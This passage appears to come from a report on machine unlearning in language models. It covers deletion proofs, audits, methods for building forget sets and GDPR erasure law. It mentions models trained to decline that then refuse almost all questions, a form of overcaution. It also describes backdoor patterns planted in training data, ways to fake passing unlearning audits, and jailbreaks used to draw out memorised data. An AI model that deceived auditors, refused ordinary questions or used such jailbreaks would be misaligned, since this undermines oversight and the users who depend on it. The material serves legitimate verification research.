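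They recommend methods that don't depend on knowing $D_0$. In one, a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before putting it online. Later, it measures how predictable the model finds that number compared with the other possible numbers. If the model never saw the chosen number, and nothing in its training depended on it, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands among the $k$ most predictable is therefore at most

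$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possibilities. With a billion possible numbers, the chance of a false positive is at most one in a million if the publisher requires a place in the top 1,000.

A similar method hides a statistical watermark in the text. Both methods leave a signal that the owner can test for with a known error rate, but the owner has to add it before anyone collects the data. They don't help the man with the lawsuit, because other people published his story years ago. The test can also miss the signal if the model learned it too weakly, so a negative result doesn't prove that the company left the article out of the training data.

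Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long passage by chance. The results from Liu and colleagues are a reason for some care, since the source might be a near-copy on another site. Extraction may be enough for someone who objects to what the model says, but a provider would still have to find the source before it could remove the right documents.

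### Records made at ingestion

Most of these difficulties arise from trying to reconstruct, after training, what went in. A provider could instead record each document's identifier, source, date and hash when collecting it. It could also record which near-copies it merged and which models it later trained on the document. When a request arrives, the provider could then look up the address of the man's page instead of guessing from the model's behaviour. These records would also make it easier to link training data to a person, which OpenAI told the Canadian regulators was difficult.

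Such records can't identify a paraphrase that nobody linked to the original, and a requester who doesn't know where the text appeared still needs a search. They also include only what the provider chose to record, so a provider that wanted to deny using a document could leave it out.

Eisenhofer and colleagues make the provider commit to its records with a hash chain, in which the program computes each value from the previous value and the next record's hash. Changing or removing one record alters every later value. If the provider has published the final value, it can't replace a record and still match that value.

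The system also uses a SNARK, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing its private inputs. The provider produces one proof when it trains the model on the committed records and another when it carries out a deletion. Users can check both proofs without seeing the dataset or the weights.

The provider must also prove that the deleted record is no longer in the training data. It keeps one list of training records and another of deleted ones, shows the requester that the record is on the deleted list, and proves that the two lists share no records. With every later training proof, the provider must show that no deleted record has returned to the training data.

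### What the proofs cost

The table gives the times that Eisenhofer and colleagues measured for very small models. The training data had 100 records of ten numbers each, and the deletions removed ten records from a linear model.

| Task | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Deleting by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
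| Deleting by subtracting stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Deleting by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The times exclude preparing the computation for the proof system, which took almost 49 minutes for deletion by retraining. The time to create a proof grew in proportion to the dataset's size, and the largest real dataset tested had only 554 records. Better proof systems would help, but this version is far from practical for language models, which have billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens.

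The fastest method in the table also offers the weakest guarantee. A proof of gradient ascent shows that the provider ran the agreed steps on the agreed records, but not that those steps made the model forget the records or left its other knowledge intact. The provider and its users would need other evidence on both points before agreeing to the method.

A dishonest provider could also re-add a deleted record under a new identifier, perhaps by inventing a user. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because a new user might legitimately have an identical record. With web text, this could happen by accident whenever the provider collects the corpus again and finds another copy of the man's page.

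The requester also has to check the proof for every later update to the model to be sure that the record stays out. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a trusted auditor could do this for users. The provider could also run the training inside secure hardware that signs a statement of what it did, which would be faster but would require everyone to trust the hardware's manufacturer. If users trust the original training run, the provider could skip the training proof and prove only the deletions.

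### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

An auditor can't prove that a provider left out a record by inspecting the updated weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so the weights don't reveal which dataset produced them.

At each training step, the provider averages the gradients from a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch that includes the man's page produces gradients of 1 and 3, which average 2. Another batch, without his page, might produce gradients of 1.5 and 2.5, which also average 2 and so change the weight by the same amount.

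A dishonest provider could therefore leave its model unchanged and write a false training log that lists the second batch. A real model has a gradient for every weight, so a perfect match is much harder to find. But an auditor who reruns the steps must allow for small errors, because different computers give slightly different results. Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that matched within this margin for standard image models and datasets.

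They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that a provider can at most prove that it followed a suitable one. This undermines using closeness to a retrained model's weights as a test of success. The earlier definition of exact unlearning is unaffected because it compares the whole range of models that two procedures could produce, though nobody can establish that range from one set of weights.

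Comparing an updated model with a retrained one is a useful way to measure quality if the provider is honest. But when a requester has reason to distrust the provider, a log that the provider writes after the request is weak evidence, because it is easier to fake than one the provider committed to before training.

### Marking data before training

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes how requesters can instead check deletion themselves using a backdoor, which is usually a form of attack. Before handing over their data, some users add a secret pattern to part of it and change the labels on those examples to one they have chosen. A model trained on those examples learns to give the chosen label whenever an input contains the pattern. After asking for deletion, a user submits new examples with the pattern and counts how often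 the model still gives that label.

Suppose the pattern works 80% of the time if the provider has kept the user's data and 10% of the time if it has deleted them. In 30 queries, the user would expect about 24 successes if the data were kept and three if they were deleted, so a wrong conclusion due to chance is unlikely. In experiments where 5% of users took part and each marked half of their data, Sommer and colleagues found that 30 queries were enough to keep the rates of false positives and false negatives below one in a thousand. The patterns were less effective when the provider tried to remove backdoors, but the test still worked.

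The users have to control their data before training and have enough of it to teach the model a pattern. They must also be able to query the model anonymously, or the provider could give them special answers. These conditions might hold for users of a photo service but not for most people who appear in a web corpus. Four of the five datasets contained images and the fifth contained news articles to be sorted by topic, so the error rates don't apply to chatbots.

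Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, add that such a test covers only marked data. If the provider later fine-tunes or prunes the model, the pattern may stop working even though the model still retains other information from those records. The user would then wrongly conclude that the provider had deleted them. The marks can also make the model less accurate or less secure. Providers already have good reason to screen their data for backdoors, and they can't easily tell a user's test from an attack.

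Xu and colleagues propose reconstructing training examples from the weights before and after the update and checking whether the deleted ones no longer appear. This method needs no marks, but a trusted third party must have access to the weights. In their experiments, some unlearning methods that rely on fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the influence of the targeted examples instead of removing it.

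### Testing the updated model's outputs

Most other checks compare the model's answers, confidence or loss before and after the update. Membership inference is common here too, and has the same weaknesses as before. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied a version of it to short memorised sequences in two small language models, using 60 reference models. The paper warns that current tests of this kind may not fully capture what large language models leak.

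Checks can also give conflicting results. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite a case in which a model passed one criterion and failed another. A provider could run several tests and publish only the passing results. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the tests before the update and requiring the provider to report every result.

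Even good output tests may not be enough, because the provider controls the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider can make an image classifier respond as if it had unlearned the requested data while leaving its internal representations unchanged. They checked such models with tests based on accuracy, membership inference and changes in predicted probabilities. The models passed 97.0% of the time when the request covered a whole class and 97.7% when it covered individual images.

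This weakness matters more for proving removal than for everyday use. Repeated tests of the chatbot's answers are the right evidence if the provider only promised that it would stop giving the man's address. But they can't show that the provider removed the influence of his data, because a model still influenced by it could give the same answers.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose examining the model's internal activity. Their method runs the model before and after unlearning on the forgotten images and on similar images that the provider kept, then uses four measures to compare how the activity changed for each set. Real unlearning should change the activity more for the forgotten images. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the method repeatedly shuffles which images count as forgotten. The unlearning passes only if at least two of the four measures show an unusually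 large difference.

This audit correctly identified genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time for classes and 94.9% of the time for individual images, averaged over three image datasets and six unlearning methods. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models and most models that had unlearned the wrong images or only received more training.

The method was worse at detecting incomplete removal. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the requested data, the method accepted the result in 84% of class requests and 65% of requests for individual images. The tests also covered only image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work.

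The auditor needs much more access than an ordinary user because it must run both versions of the model in a system that accurately reports their internal activity. Zhou and colleagues assume this system is trustworthy and don't address whether the provider deploys the same model it submits for inspection. The auditor would have to confirm that separately, for instance by comparing a hash of the inspected weights with a hash of the deployed weights.

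## Letting the provider compile the forget set

If the man with the lawsuit sends only his name and a one-line description, the provider must work out what to unlearn. It can search its training corpus for passages about him, or question the model and turn the answers into a forget set. A search finds documents whose influence the provider could remove, but it may miss other text from which the model learned the same thing. Questioning shows what the model outputs about him but doesn't identify the training documents behind those answers.

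### How far a song spreads through a corpus

A song should be easy to search for, since the provider can look up its exact words. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 chart songs and 50 books. They wanted a model to stop reciting a work but still answer questions about it.

Jha and colleagues found parts of one of the songs, "Never Gonna Give You Up", in at least 147 documents in a corpus from the later training of the open OLMo 3 models. Besides lyrics pages, these documents include a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming forum post that uses the lyrics as filler text, and a food review that inserts the chorus into a passage about a sandwich. Matching runs of at least five words covered 94.2% of the song, and runs of at least 25 words covered 56.4%. A provider that looked only for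 lyrics pages would miss most of the places where the song appears in the corpus.

Text that matches a song's lyrics can be older than the song. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the corpus's cut-off date, but about 20% of its lyrics appear in the corpus in runs of seven or more words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A provider that unlearned every match would train its model to forget the poem.

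A model can sometimes predict text it was never trained on, which leaves the provider no document to find. Two of the models that Jha and colleagues examined are older than The Weeknd's "Drive", yet both gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus, because the chorus repeats itself and the prompt already contained the words that came next. Exact searches also miss near-copies, which Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found can be enough for a model to complete a passage.

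### Unlearning what the search finds

Jha and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they requested the removal of 50 works that it could partly recite (38 for one model, which could recite fewer). They gave the model 100 characters of a work and counted the next 100 as extractable if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of reproducing them word for word.

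They compiled three forget sets for each model. Two came from running BM25, a standard keyword search, on different corpora, and the third came from an exact-match search. They then unlearned each set with SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the original model.

On average, the number of extractable passages fell by 20.5% to 21.6% in the requested works and by 23.4% to 26.2% in the other works. So the provider would have suppressed the works it meant to leave alone slightly more than the ones it meant to remove. Llama 3.1 8B began with 599 extractable passages from the requested works and 11,130 from the others. One of the keyword sets removed about 170 of the 599 and 5,700 of the 11,130.

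The corpora came from the OLMo 3 project, so for the other four models they were only a stand-in for the real training data. A provider that searched its own corpus might do better, but having the right corpus is not enough. Of the two OLMo models, the larger lost 43% to 45% of the requested passages and 31% to 36% of the others, while the smaller lost less than 2% of the requested passages.

Jha and colleagues also unlearned the text of the requested works directly, without the search. They split it into the same passages that they used for testing. This removed 99.4% of the extractable passages from the requested works, but also 86.3% of those from other works. Average scores on general tests fell by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point or less for the sets retrieved by search.

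They present this as a stress test, because a real provider wouldn't know the test passages. But a songwriter who asks for a song's removal can supply the lyrics, or the provider can find them in a lyrics database. For verbatim copying, the work itself is probably a better starting point than a search for its traces, though testing on the training passages may exaggerate the advantage.

Most providers might not mind if their model also stopped reciting other people's lyrics, but they would object if it stopped quoting public-domain books or forgot what the works were about. Average accuracy on questions about the works' contents fell by only 1.1 to 1.5 points with the retrieved sets and by 6.5 points with the full text, though one model lost 21.9 points in the full-text case.

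Jha and colleagues suspect that the forgetting spread to other works because songs share phrases and sources. This fits their finding that the full-text sets suppressed 99.5% of extractable passages in other songs but only 66.9% in other books. The retain set may also have contributed, since it consisted entirely of Wikipedia text and so didn't train the model to keep reciting other works. A retain set with other lyrics and books might have made the forgetting more selective, but they didn't test one.

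### The same forget set with different methods

The results also depended heavily on the unlearning method. Jha and colleagues used the same forget sets with SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself whose preference for the memorised words has been lowered. The table gives averages for three of the smaller models, and the last column is the change in average score on general tests, in percentage points.

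| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer extractable passages, other works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Text of the works | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Text of the works | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
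| Text of the works | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL removed almost everything using the text found by keyword search, so SimNPO's poor result with the same text doesn't show that keyword search can't find the right text. RMU's results varied even more between models, which can't be seen from its average. With the keyword set, RMU removed 97.0% of the requested passages from Llama and almost none from the other two models. It also cut Llama's average score on the general tests by 38.5 points.

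Some of these gaps may come from the settings. SimNPO made one pass over the data, while the other two methods made two. Its forget loss also had an eighth of the weight of theirs, although losses from different methods aren't directly comparable. The forget sets differed in size too. For Llama, the keyword search in the table produced 2,901 passages and the full text produced 8,513, so the full text led to more updates.

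No combination of forget set, method and model suppressed the requested works while leaving most of the others unaffected. A provider can't approve a forget set just by reading it, because the same set can do almost nothing with one method and badly damage the model with another. The provider has to test the set with the method and the model.

CleanSlate doesn't test private facts. The man's lawsuit may appear on only a few pages, which would make it easier to unlearn selectively than a famous chorus. But his story has no fixed wording to search for.

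### Building a forget set from the model's answers

A provider can avoid the corpus by having a language model write the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) does this for broad subjects, using textbook-style material. That could work for a subject such as biosecurity, which any capable model knows about, but it wouldn't work for a private individual, because only the model that memorised his details can reproduce them.

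Li and colleagues, who proposed replacing the requester's list with an anchor, designed a method called MAGE that questions the target model itself. It starts by asking the model ten times to write short statements about the target, then extracts the people, places, dates and other named items from each answer. An item $v$ gets the score

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of answers that mention } v}{N},$$

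where $N$ is the number of answers. Suppose the model mentions the man's town in eight answers, his lawsuit in four and a university in one. The scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, MAGE keeps the town and the lawsuit and discards the university as probable noise.

MAGE then prompts the model to explain how each remaining item relates to the man, which may bring up new items, such as the judge. Li and colleagues call the resulting network a memory graph. Each link points from an item to something that came up in the model's answers about it. If answers about the lawsuit brought up the judge three times and the courthouse once, the links get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. MAGE went two steps out from real celebrities and three from fictitious authors, about whom the model had less information.

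To choose what to unlearn, MAGE takes random walks through the graph, starting from the target. The chance of moving from item $u$ to item $v$ is proportional to

$$\frac{w(u,v)}{1 + \mathrm{vis}(v)},$$

where $w(u,v)$ is the weight of the link and $\mathrm{vis}(v)$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$. From the lawsuit, the first walk goes to the judge 75% of the time. After one visit, the judge's weight drops to 0.375 while the courthouse's stays at 0.25, so the chance of returning to the judge is 60%. This means that the forget set contains more of what the model mentions most, but also some of the rest.

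For each pair of linked items on a walk, the model writes a factual statement and turns it into a question and answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and the answer is Taylor Swift. The provider then trains the model against the answer only.

MAGE also builds a neighbour set from walks that avoid the target. When the target is Taylor Swift, the set includes a question whose answer is Ed Sheeran. The provider can use these questions to preserve what the model knows about related people.

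The direction of the questions matters to the man because people type his name and get the facts. In the Taylor Swift example, the question states the fact and the answer is the name. A model that forgets one direction may not forget the other. The instructions in the paper's appendix tell the model to put the target's name in the question instead, so it isn't clear which form the experiments mainly used.

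### How well MAGE worked

Li and colleagues tested MAGE on Llama-2-7B-Chat with eight celebrities from RWKU. The table compares MAGE with RWKU's own forget set. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.678 on questions about the targets (lower is better) and 0.690 on neighbouring facts (higher is better).

| Method | Targets, benchmark's set | Targets, MAGE's set | Neighbours, benchmark's set | Neighbours, MAGE's set |
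|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.596 | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| NPO | 0.640 | 0.330 | 0.651 | 0.404 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.526 | 0.486 | 0.645 | 0.584 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.644 | 0.616 |

MAGE's sets led to more forgetting with three of the four methods. The improvement was by far the biggest with NPO, where the score on the targets fell by 0.348. But the score on neighbouring facts fell by 0.286, so the model lost nearly as much about related people as about the targets. Its score on a trivia test fell from 0.406 to 0.166, although its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that MAGE preserves the model's overall usefulness, but the NPO result doesn't fit that conclusion well.

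Using MAGE's own neighbour set instead of Wikipedia text raised the neighbour score by only 0.013 to 0.019. On the smaller Phi-3-mini model, MAGE's sets had little effect on the targets when combined with a retain loss or a drift penalty.

TOFU's fictitious authors are a better test for a private person, because the model knows relatively little about them and the benchmark's own forget set contains exactly what the model learned. This original set generally caused more forgetting than MAGE's. With gradient ascent, the probability of the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.035 with the original set and to 0.149 with MAGE's. The model's written answers still contained 45% of the correct wording after MAGE, compared with 7% after the original set. The pattern was the same with NPO. The exception was gradient ascent with a drift penalty, where the probability fell to 0.471 with the original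 set and 0.158 with MAGE's.

The original set also did more damage to the model's knowledge of other fictitious authors. With gradient ascent, the score on those authors fell from 0.713 to 0.191 with the original set and to 0.445 with MAGE's. But MAGE's set did more damage for real authors, whose score fell from 0.167 to 0.005 with it and rose slightly with the original set.

Li and colleagues compared the facts in MAGE's forget set for one fictitious author with his actual profile. The set included his birthplace, an award, some of his books and both a correct and a wrong birth year. It also listed several books he never wrote, and it left out his gender and his parents' jobs. Li and colleagues explain that MAGE tends to miss facts that don't centre on a named item. Many private facts, such as a medical condition or a past addiction, could be of this kind.

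### Checking whether the model repeats itself

Kim and colleagues, whose experiment showed how badly a list can work when it doesn't match the model's knowledge, also developed CONFS (short for "confession to forget set"), a method for building a better list. Like MAGE, CONFS starts from a name, but it breaks the answers into single facts and checks each one.

The provider prompts the target model five times for everything it can recall about the person. A second language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, splits each answer into units with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the man, hometown, Leeds". GPT-4o may also suggest a question to fill a gap, such as when a book mentioned in an author's answers came out. The provider puts that question to the target model, which can answer or reply that it doesn't know.

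GPT-4o then turns every unit into a question. The target model answers each question five more times, and a smaller model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original one. CONFS keeps the fact if the average probability is below 0.7. This test is fairly loose. If the five probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, so the fact stays in the forget set even though three of the five answers probably contradict it.

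Kim and colleagues compared the results with the 400 question-answer pairs that a model had learned about 20 fictitious authors. The check reduced the list from 757 items to 300 and raised the share that matched a real item from 22.7% to 43.0%. The final list covered 37.8% of the 400 pairs, about twice as much as the two simpler methods of questioning the model.

These figures probably understate CONFS's coverage. An original answer might give an author's name, city and country together, while CONFS splits these into separate questions and gets no credit for any of them. In more than half of the apparent misses, the list contained at least part of the answer, but it still left out a substantial amount.

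The next table shows Kim and colleagues' results from unlearning with this list. Each figure is the average probability of the correct answers after unlearning. Before unlearning, it was about 0.99 for both groups.

| Method | Targets, complete list | Targets, CONFS | Other authors, complete list | Other authors, CONFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.303 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.621 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.448 | 0.521 | 0.843 | 0.781 |
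| NPO | 0.318 | 0.443 | 0.353 | 0.681 |
| Training to decline | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.684 | 0.777 |

CONFS came fairly close to the complete list in making the model forget the targets, and it usually did much less damage to knowledge of the other authors. With plain gradient ascent, it produced slightly less forgetting but preserved almost half of the knowledge that the complete list destroyed. However, the complete list was a third longer, so it probably led to more updates, which could explain some of the extra damage.

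The probabilities make the last row look better than it is. After the model was trained to decline, its written answers about the other authors contained only about 2% of the correct wording with either list, because it had learned to refuse almost every question.

On real celebrities, CONFS worked only a little better than the benchmark's forget set with gradient ascent or NPO. It helped more when the model learned to decline questions. The score on direct questions about the targets was then 0.368 with CONFS and 0.525 with the benchmark's set, but the score on direct questions about neighbouring facts was also slightly lower, at 0.488 compared with 0.529.

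Both methods require little enough computation to be practical. CONFS took about four minutes per author on one graphics processor. MAGE took an average of 14 rounds of questions for a fictitious author and 88 for a celebrity, with up to ten answers per round. The provider would have to repeat the work for each model, because different models retain different information. Li and colleagues compared three models' graphs for Taylor Swift and found few items in common.

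### What an anchor protects against

With an anchor, the man doesn't have to upload a list of private facts. An attacker also can't slip altered images or extra copies of "please" into the forget set, because the provider writes all the examples. Both benefits follow from how the method works. But Li and colleagues' main experiments used only honest anchors for celebrities and fictitious authors, so they don't show how well MAGE withstands an attack.

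A name is easier to submit than a list of documents. A company could ask a provider to forget a competitor, or a politician's opponents could ask it to forget the politician. Li and colleagues say that anchors make requests easier to audit. A reviewer can check the content more quickly by reading one line instead of a thousand questions, but this doesn't help the reviewer decide whether the sender has the right to ask.

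The proxy attack described by Li, Zhu and colleagues needs only names, so anchors don't prevent that either.

The one-line description helps the provider tell people with the same name apart, but it may also influence the model's answers if the provider puts it in the prompt. A requester who describes a man as a convicted fraudster might get the model to write about crimes it wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. The provider would then still be unlearning statements that came from the requester. It would be safer to use the description only to identify the man, and to write a neutral one for the prompt.

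### A new file about the requester

Questioning the model creates a collection of everything it can be made to produce about the man. This may be worse than the list he avoided uploading, because it could include facts he didn't know the model had, false rumours, and details about his relatives and the other party to the lawsuit.

Some methods search for the most sensitive material. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the target model write its own forget set for a broad subject. It then uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, to draw out what ordinary questions miss. It also keeps question-answer pairs that are unusually predictable to the model, since the model is more likely to have memorised those. This should make the forgetting more thorough, but if a provider used the method to compile a forget set about a person, the resulting file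 would also be more damaging.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CONFS could expose sensitive information, but point out that it reveals only what the model has already memorised. The file could still do harm. The model may give the man's address only in answer to unusual questions, whereas an employee or a thief could open the file and, within a minute, read his address alongside details of his family and his lawsuit.

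In the main CONFS experiments, the facts also went to GPT-4o, which another company runs. The provider can avoid this by using small open models instead. When Kim and colleagues did so, the quality of the list fell only slightly, from 0.402 to 0.382 and 0.373 on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage.

The provider should confirm a requester's identity before showing them the file, as it should with a match from the corpus. It should delete the file once it no longer needs it for unlearning or checking the result.

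### Errors that the model repeats

Both MAGE and CONFS treat repetition as a sign that a model has memorised something. But Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that models often repeat the same wrong answer. They asked each question 15 times and looked for errors that never varied. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose.

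A standard consistency-based test detected varying errors well, with AUROC scores of 0.82 to 0.92. On stable errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse.

A stable error often belongs in the forget set, since the man will also want to remove the chatbot's false claim that he lost a case he won. Li and colleagues varied the proportion of correct statements from none to all, and the results of gradient ascent barely changed. This is consistent with the harm from never-learned facts in the TOFU experiment, because a model already assigns high probability to its own mistakes.

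The danger is that the model may attribute a fact to the wrong person. If it has confused the man with a surgeon of the same name, it may say every time that he is a surgeon. The statement will pass the consistency check, and the provider will train the model against true information about someone else.

A second model could catch some of these mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when one model repeated an error, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They also detected stable errors more reliably by passing the answers through a second model. But a second model may know nothing about a private individual, and asking another company's model would disclose the claims. For the man, searching the provider's own corpus would be a better check, because it could show that the surgeon's pages describe a different person.

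### How the provider sets the scope

The provider can't tell from a name how much the model should forget. Xu and colleagues distinguish requests about a whole domain, such as the world of Harry Potter, from requests about particular statements. Their method has the model write widely about a domain but only reword a statement in different ways.

The man's request falls between the two. He wants the model to forget his address and his lawsuit, but perhaps not the novel he published. MAGE and CONFS would both collect facts about the novel and train the model to forget them. To prevent this, he has to give the provider more than his name. He can still ask it to remove his home address and any account of the lawsuit without saying what the address is or how the case ended.

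A provider may also make the scope too narrow, since a shorter list costs less and does less damage to its model. It can do this without deleting any facts from the list, by asking fewer questions or raising the threshold. When Li and colleagues reduced the forget set's coverage of the memory graph, the model forgot less about the targets, while its knowledge of neighbouring facts stayed about the same. A test that measures only damage would therefore not show that the list was too short.

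Even the ordinary settings can miss a leak. Suppose one answer in twenty mentions the man's address. MAGE asks for ten answers and, with a threshold of 0.2, keeps only items that appear in at least two of them. The chance that the address appears in none or just one is

$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.91.$$

The first round of questions would therefore leave the address off the list about 91% of the time, though a later question about his town might still bring it up. If it stayed off the list and a thousand people asked the chatbot about him, about 50 would see the address. The provider might not notice, because if it writes its test questions from the same list, it won't ask about the address.

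## Who may ask, who decides and who checks

Letting either the requester or the provider define a forget set alone has weaknesses. They could share the work instead, as people and companies already do with requests to delete a record, a search result or a pirated film.

### Erasure under EU law

The GDPR's right to erasure isn't absolute. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, sets out the conditions in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds:

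- the organisation no longer needs the data;
- the person has withdrawn consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis;
- the person has successfully objected to the processing;
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The organisation can still refuse under five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims.

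The man with the lawsuit never consented, so he would probably object to the use of his data. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, someone can object on grounds relating to their own situation when a developer relies on its "legitimate interest" in using the data. The developer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

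These rights apply to the training data. According to CNIL's summary of a December 2024 EDPB opinion, the GDPR often covers models trained on personal data too, because they can memorise it. CNIL wants developers to tell people whether they have treated a request as covering the data, the model or both. Otherwise, the man might think his address had been removed from the chatbot when the provider had only deleted a web page from its archive.

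### What the requester has to supply

CNIL doesn't expect him to write a forget set. If the provider can't find him in its data, he can offer further details, such as a username, a photograph or the addresses of the web pages. The provider may use these only to handle his request, and it must have reasonable doubts before it asks for proof that the data are his. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation should also collect no more personal data than it needs. A provider could therefore have trouble justifying a demand for all ten of his facts if two web addresses would be enough.

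A chatbot's developer can ask the person making the request for prompts that they think reveal memorised data. CNIL also recommends that the developer question the model using carefully chosen prompts. If the developer still has the training data, it can first search that data for information about the person, then test whether the model has memorised what it found. This combines the two ways of compiling a forget set, searching the corpus and questioning the model. It should also help the provider notice when an answer came from a web search rather than the model, in which case unlearning would achieve nothing.

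CNIL recommends a fairly open reply. A provider that finds memorised data should confirm it and, if the man has asked for a copy, send him examples of the outputs. If it still has the training data, it should confirm that it used his data and say that the model may have memorised them. A neutral reply that hides whether the provider found anything wouldn't meet these recommendations, though it would protect him from an impostor. The provider therefore has to rely mainly on the identity check for that protection.

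CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) required developers who scrape the web to keep the address of every page they collect. The current guidance requires adequate documentation of sources but not every address, and a developer that can't identify people in its training data needn't keep the data just to answer requests. This helps data minimisation, but a provider can follow the guidance and still have no way to check a request against its corpus.

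### When a provider can refuse

According to CNIL, how a developer should respond depends on the sensitivity of the data, the harm that disclosure would do, and the cost of responding. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that properly describes the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim. Even though that person hadn't objected to being in the training data, the developer should in principle offer a solution.

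The man is closer to the second case. Even so, he might get only a filter. CNIL accepts a filter when retraining would be disproportionate, provided that the filter is effective and hard to bypass. It prefers filters that detect personal data in general to a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist can reveal who is on it.

The usual deadline is one month, which a provider can extend by two more months for complex or numerous requests. CNIL allows providers to batch requests for periodic retraining, with a filter in the meantime if the retraining will come too late. It also warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

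A provider can also refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on the scope of this exception in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), an Austrian man signed up for a German optician's newsletter and, less than two weeks later, asked for a copy of his data. The court held that even a first request can be excessive if the organisation demonstrates that the person had abusive intent, such as setting up a claim for compensation. A public record of many similar requests followed by claims can count as evidence.

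The judgment concerns requests for access, but the same article of the GDPR covers erasure, so providers may well rely on the judgment against hostile unlearning requests. They would struggle to prove intent, because a forget set in which every third question contains "please" could come from an attacker or from someone who writes politely.

### Proposed changes to the rules on abuse

The European Commission proposed changes to this article in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Mondaq explains that the changes would let an organisation charge for or reject an access request from someone who "abuses" the right for purposes other than data protection. The organisation would still have to show that the request was abusive, but only to a "reasonable level".

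EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, points to Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Access also helps with erasure, because people can find out what an organisation holds before they decide what to have deleted, which the EDPB lists as good practice.

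Some governments wanted to go further. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a negotiating note from June, describes their suggestion that an organisation should need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. The Council's presidency replied that this would affect people's ability to use their rights, didn't match the court's recent case law, and could lead to inconsistent practice and more disputes.

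The governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Until a change becomes law, the provider has to prove abuse.

### How organisations judge these requests

In 2025, thirty-two European regulators examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as average. More than a dozen reported problems with the exceptions to erasure, which some organisations applied without considering the individual case. Some online newspapers and similar outlets cited freedom of expression but had no record of weighing it against the person's interests. A few regulators found organisations that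 didn't document why they had refused requests, and some organisations couldn't say how many they had refused.

This is a reason to be wary of letting providers judge themselves, though it shows carelessness more than bad faith. Regulators that carried out formal enforcement found that refusals were generally justified. Most of the 764 organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and 431 of them were public bodies. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a large AI company with a legal department would behave, although it would have a stronger financial reason to refuse.

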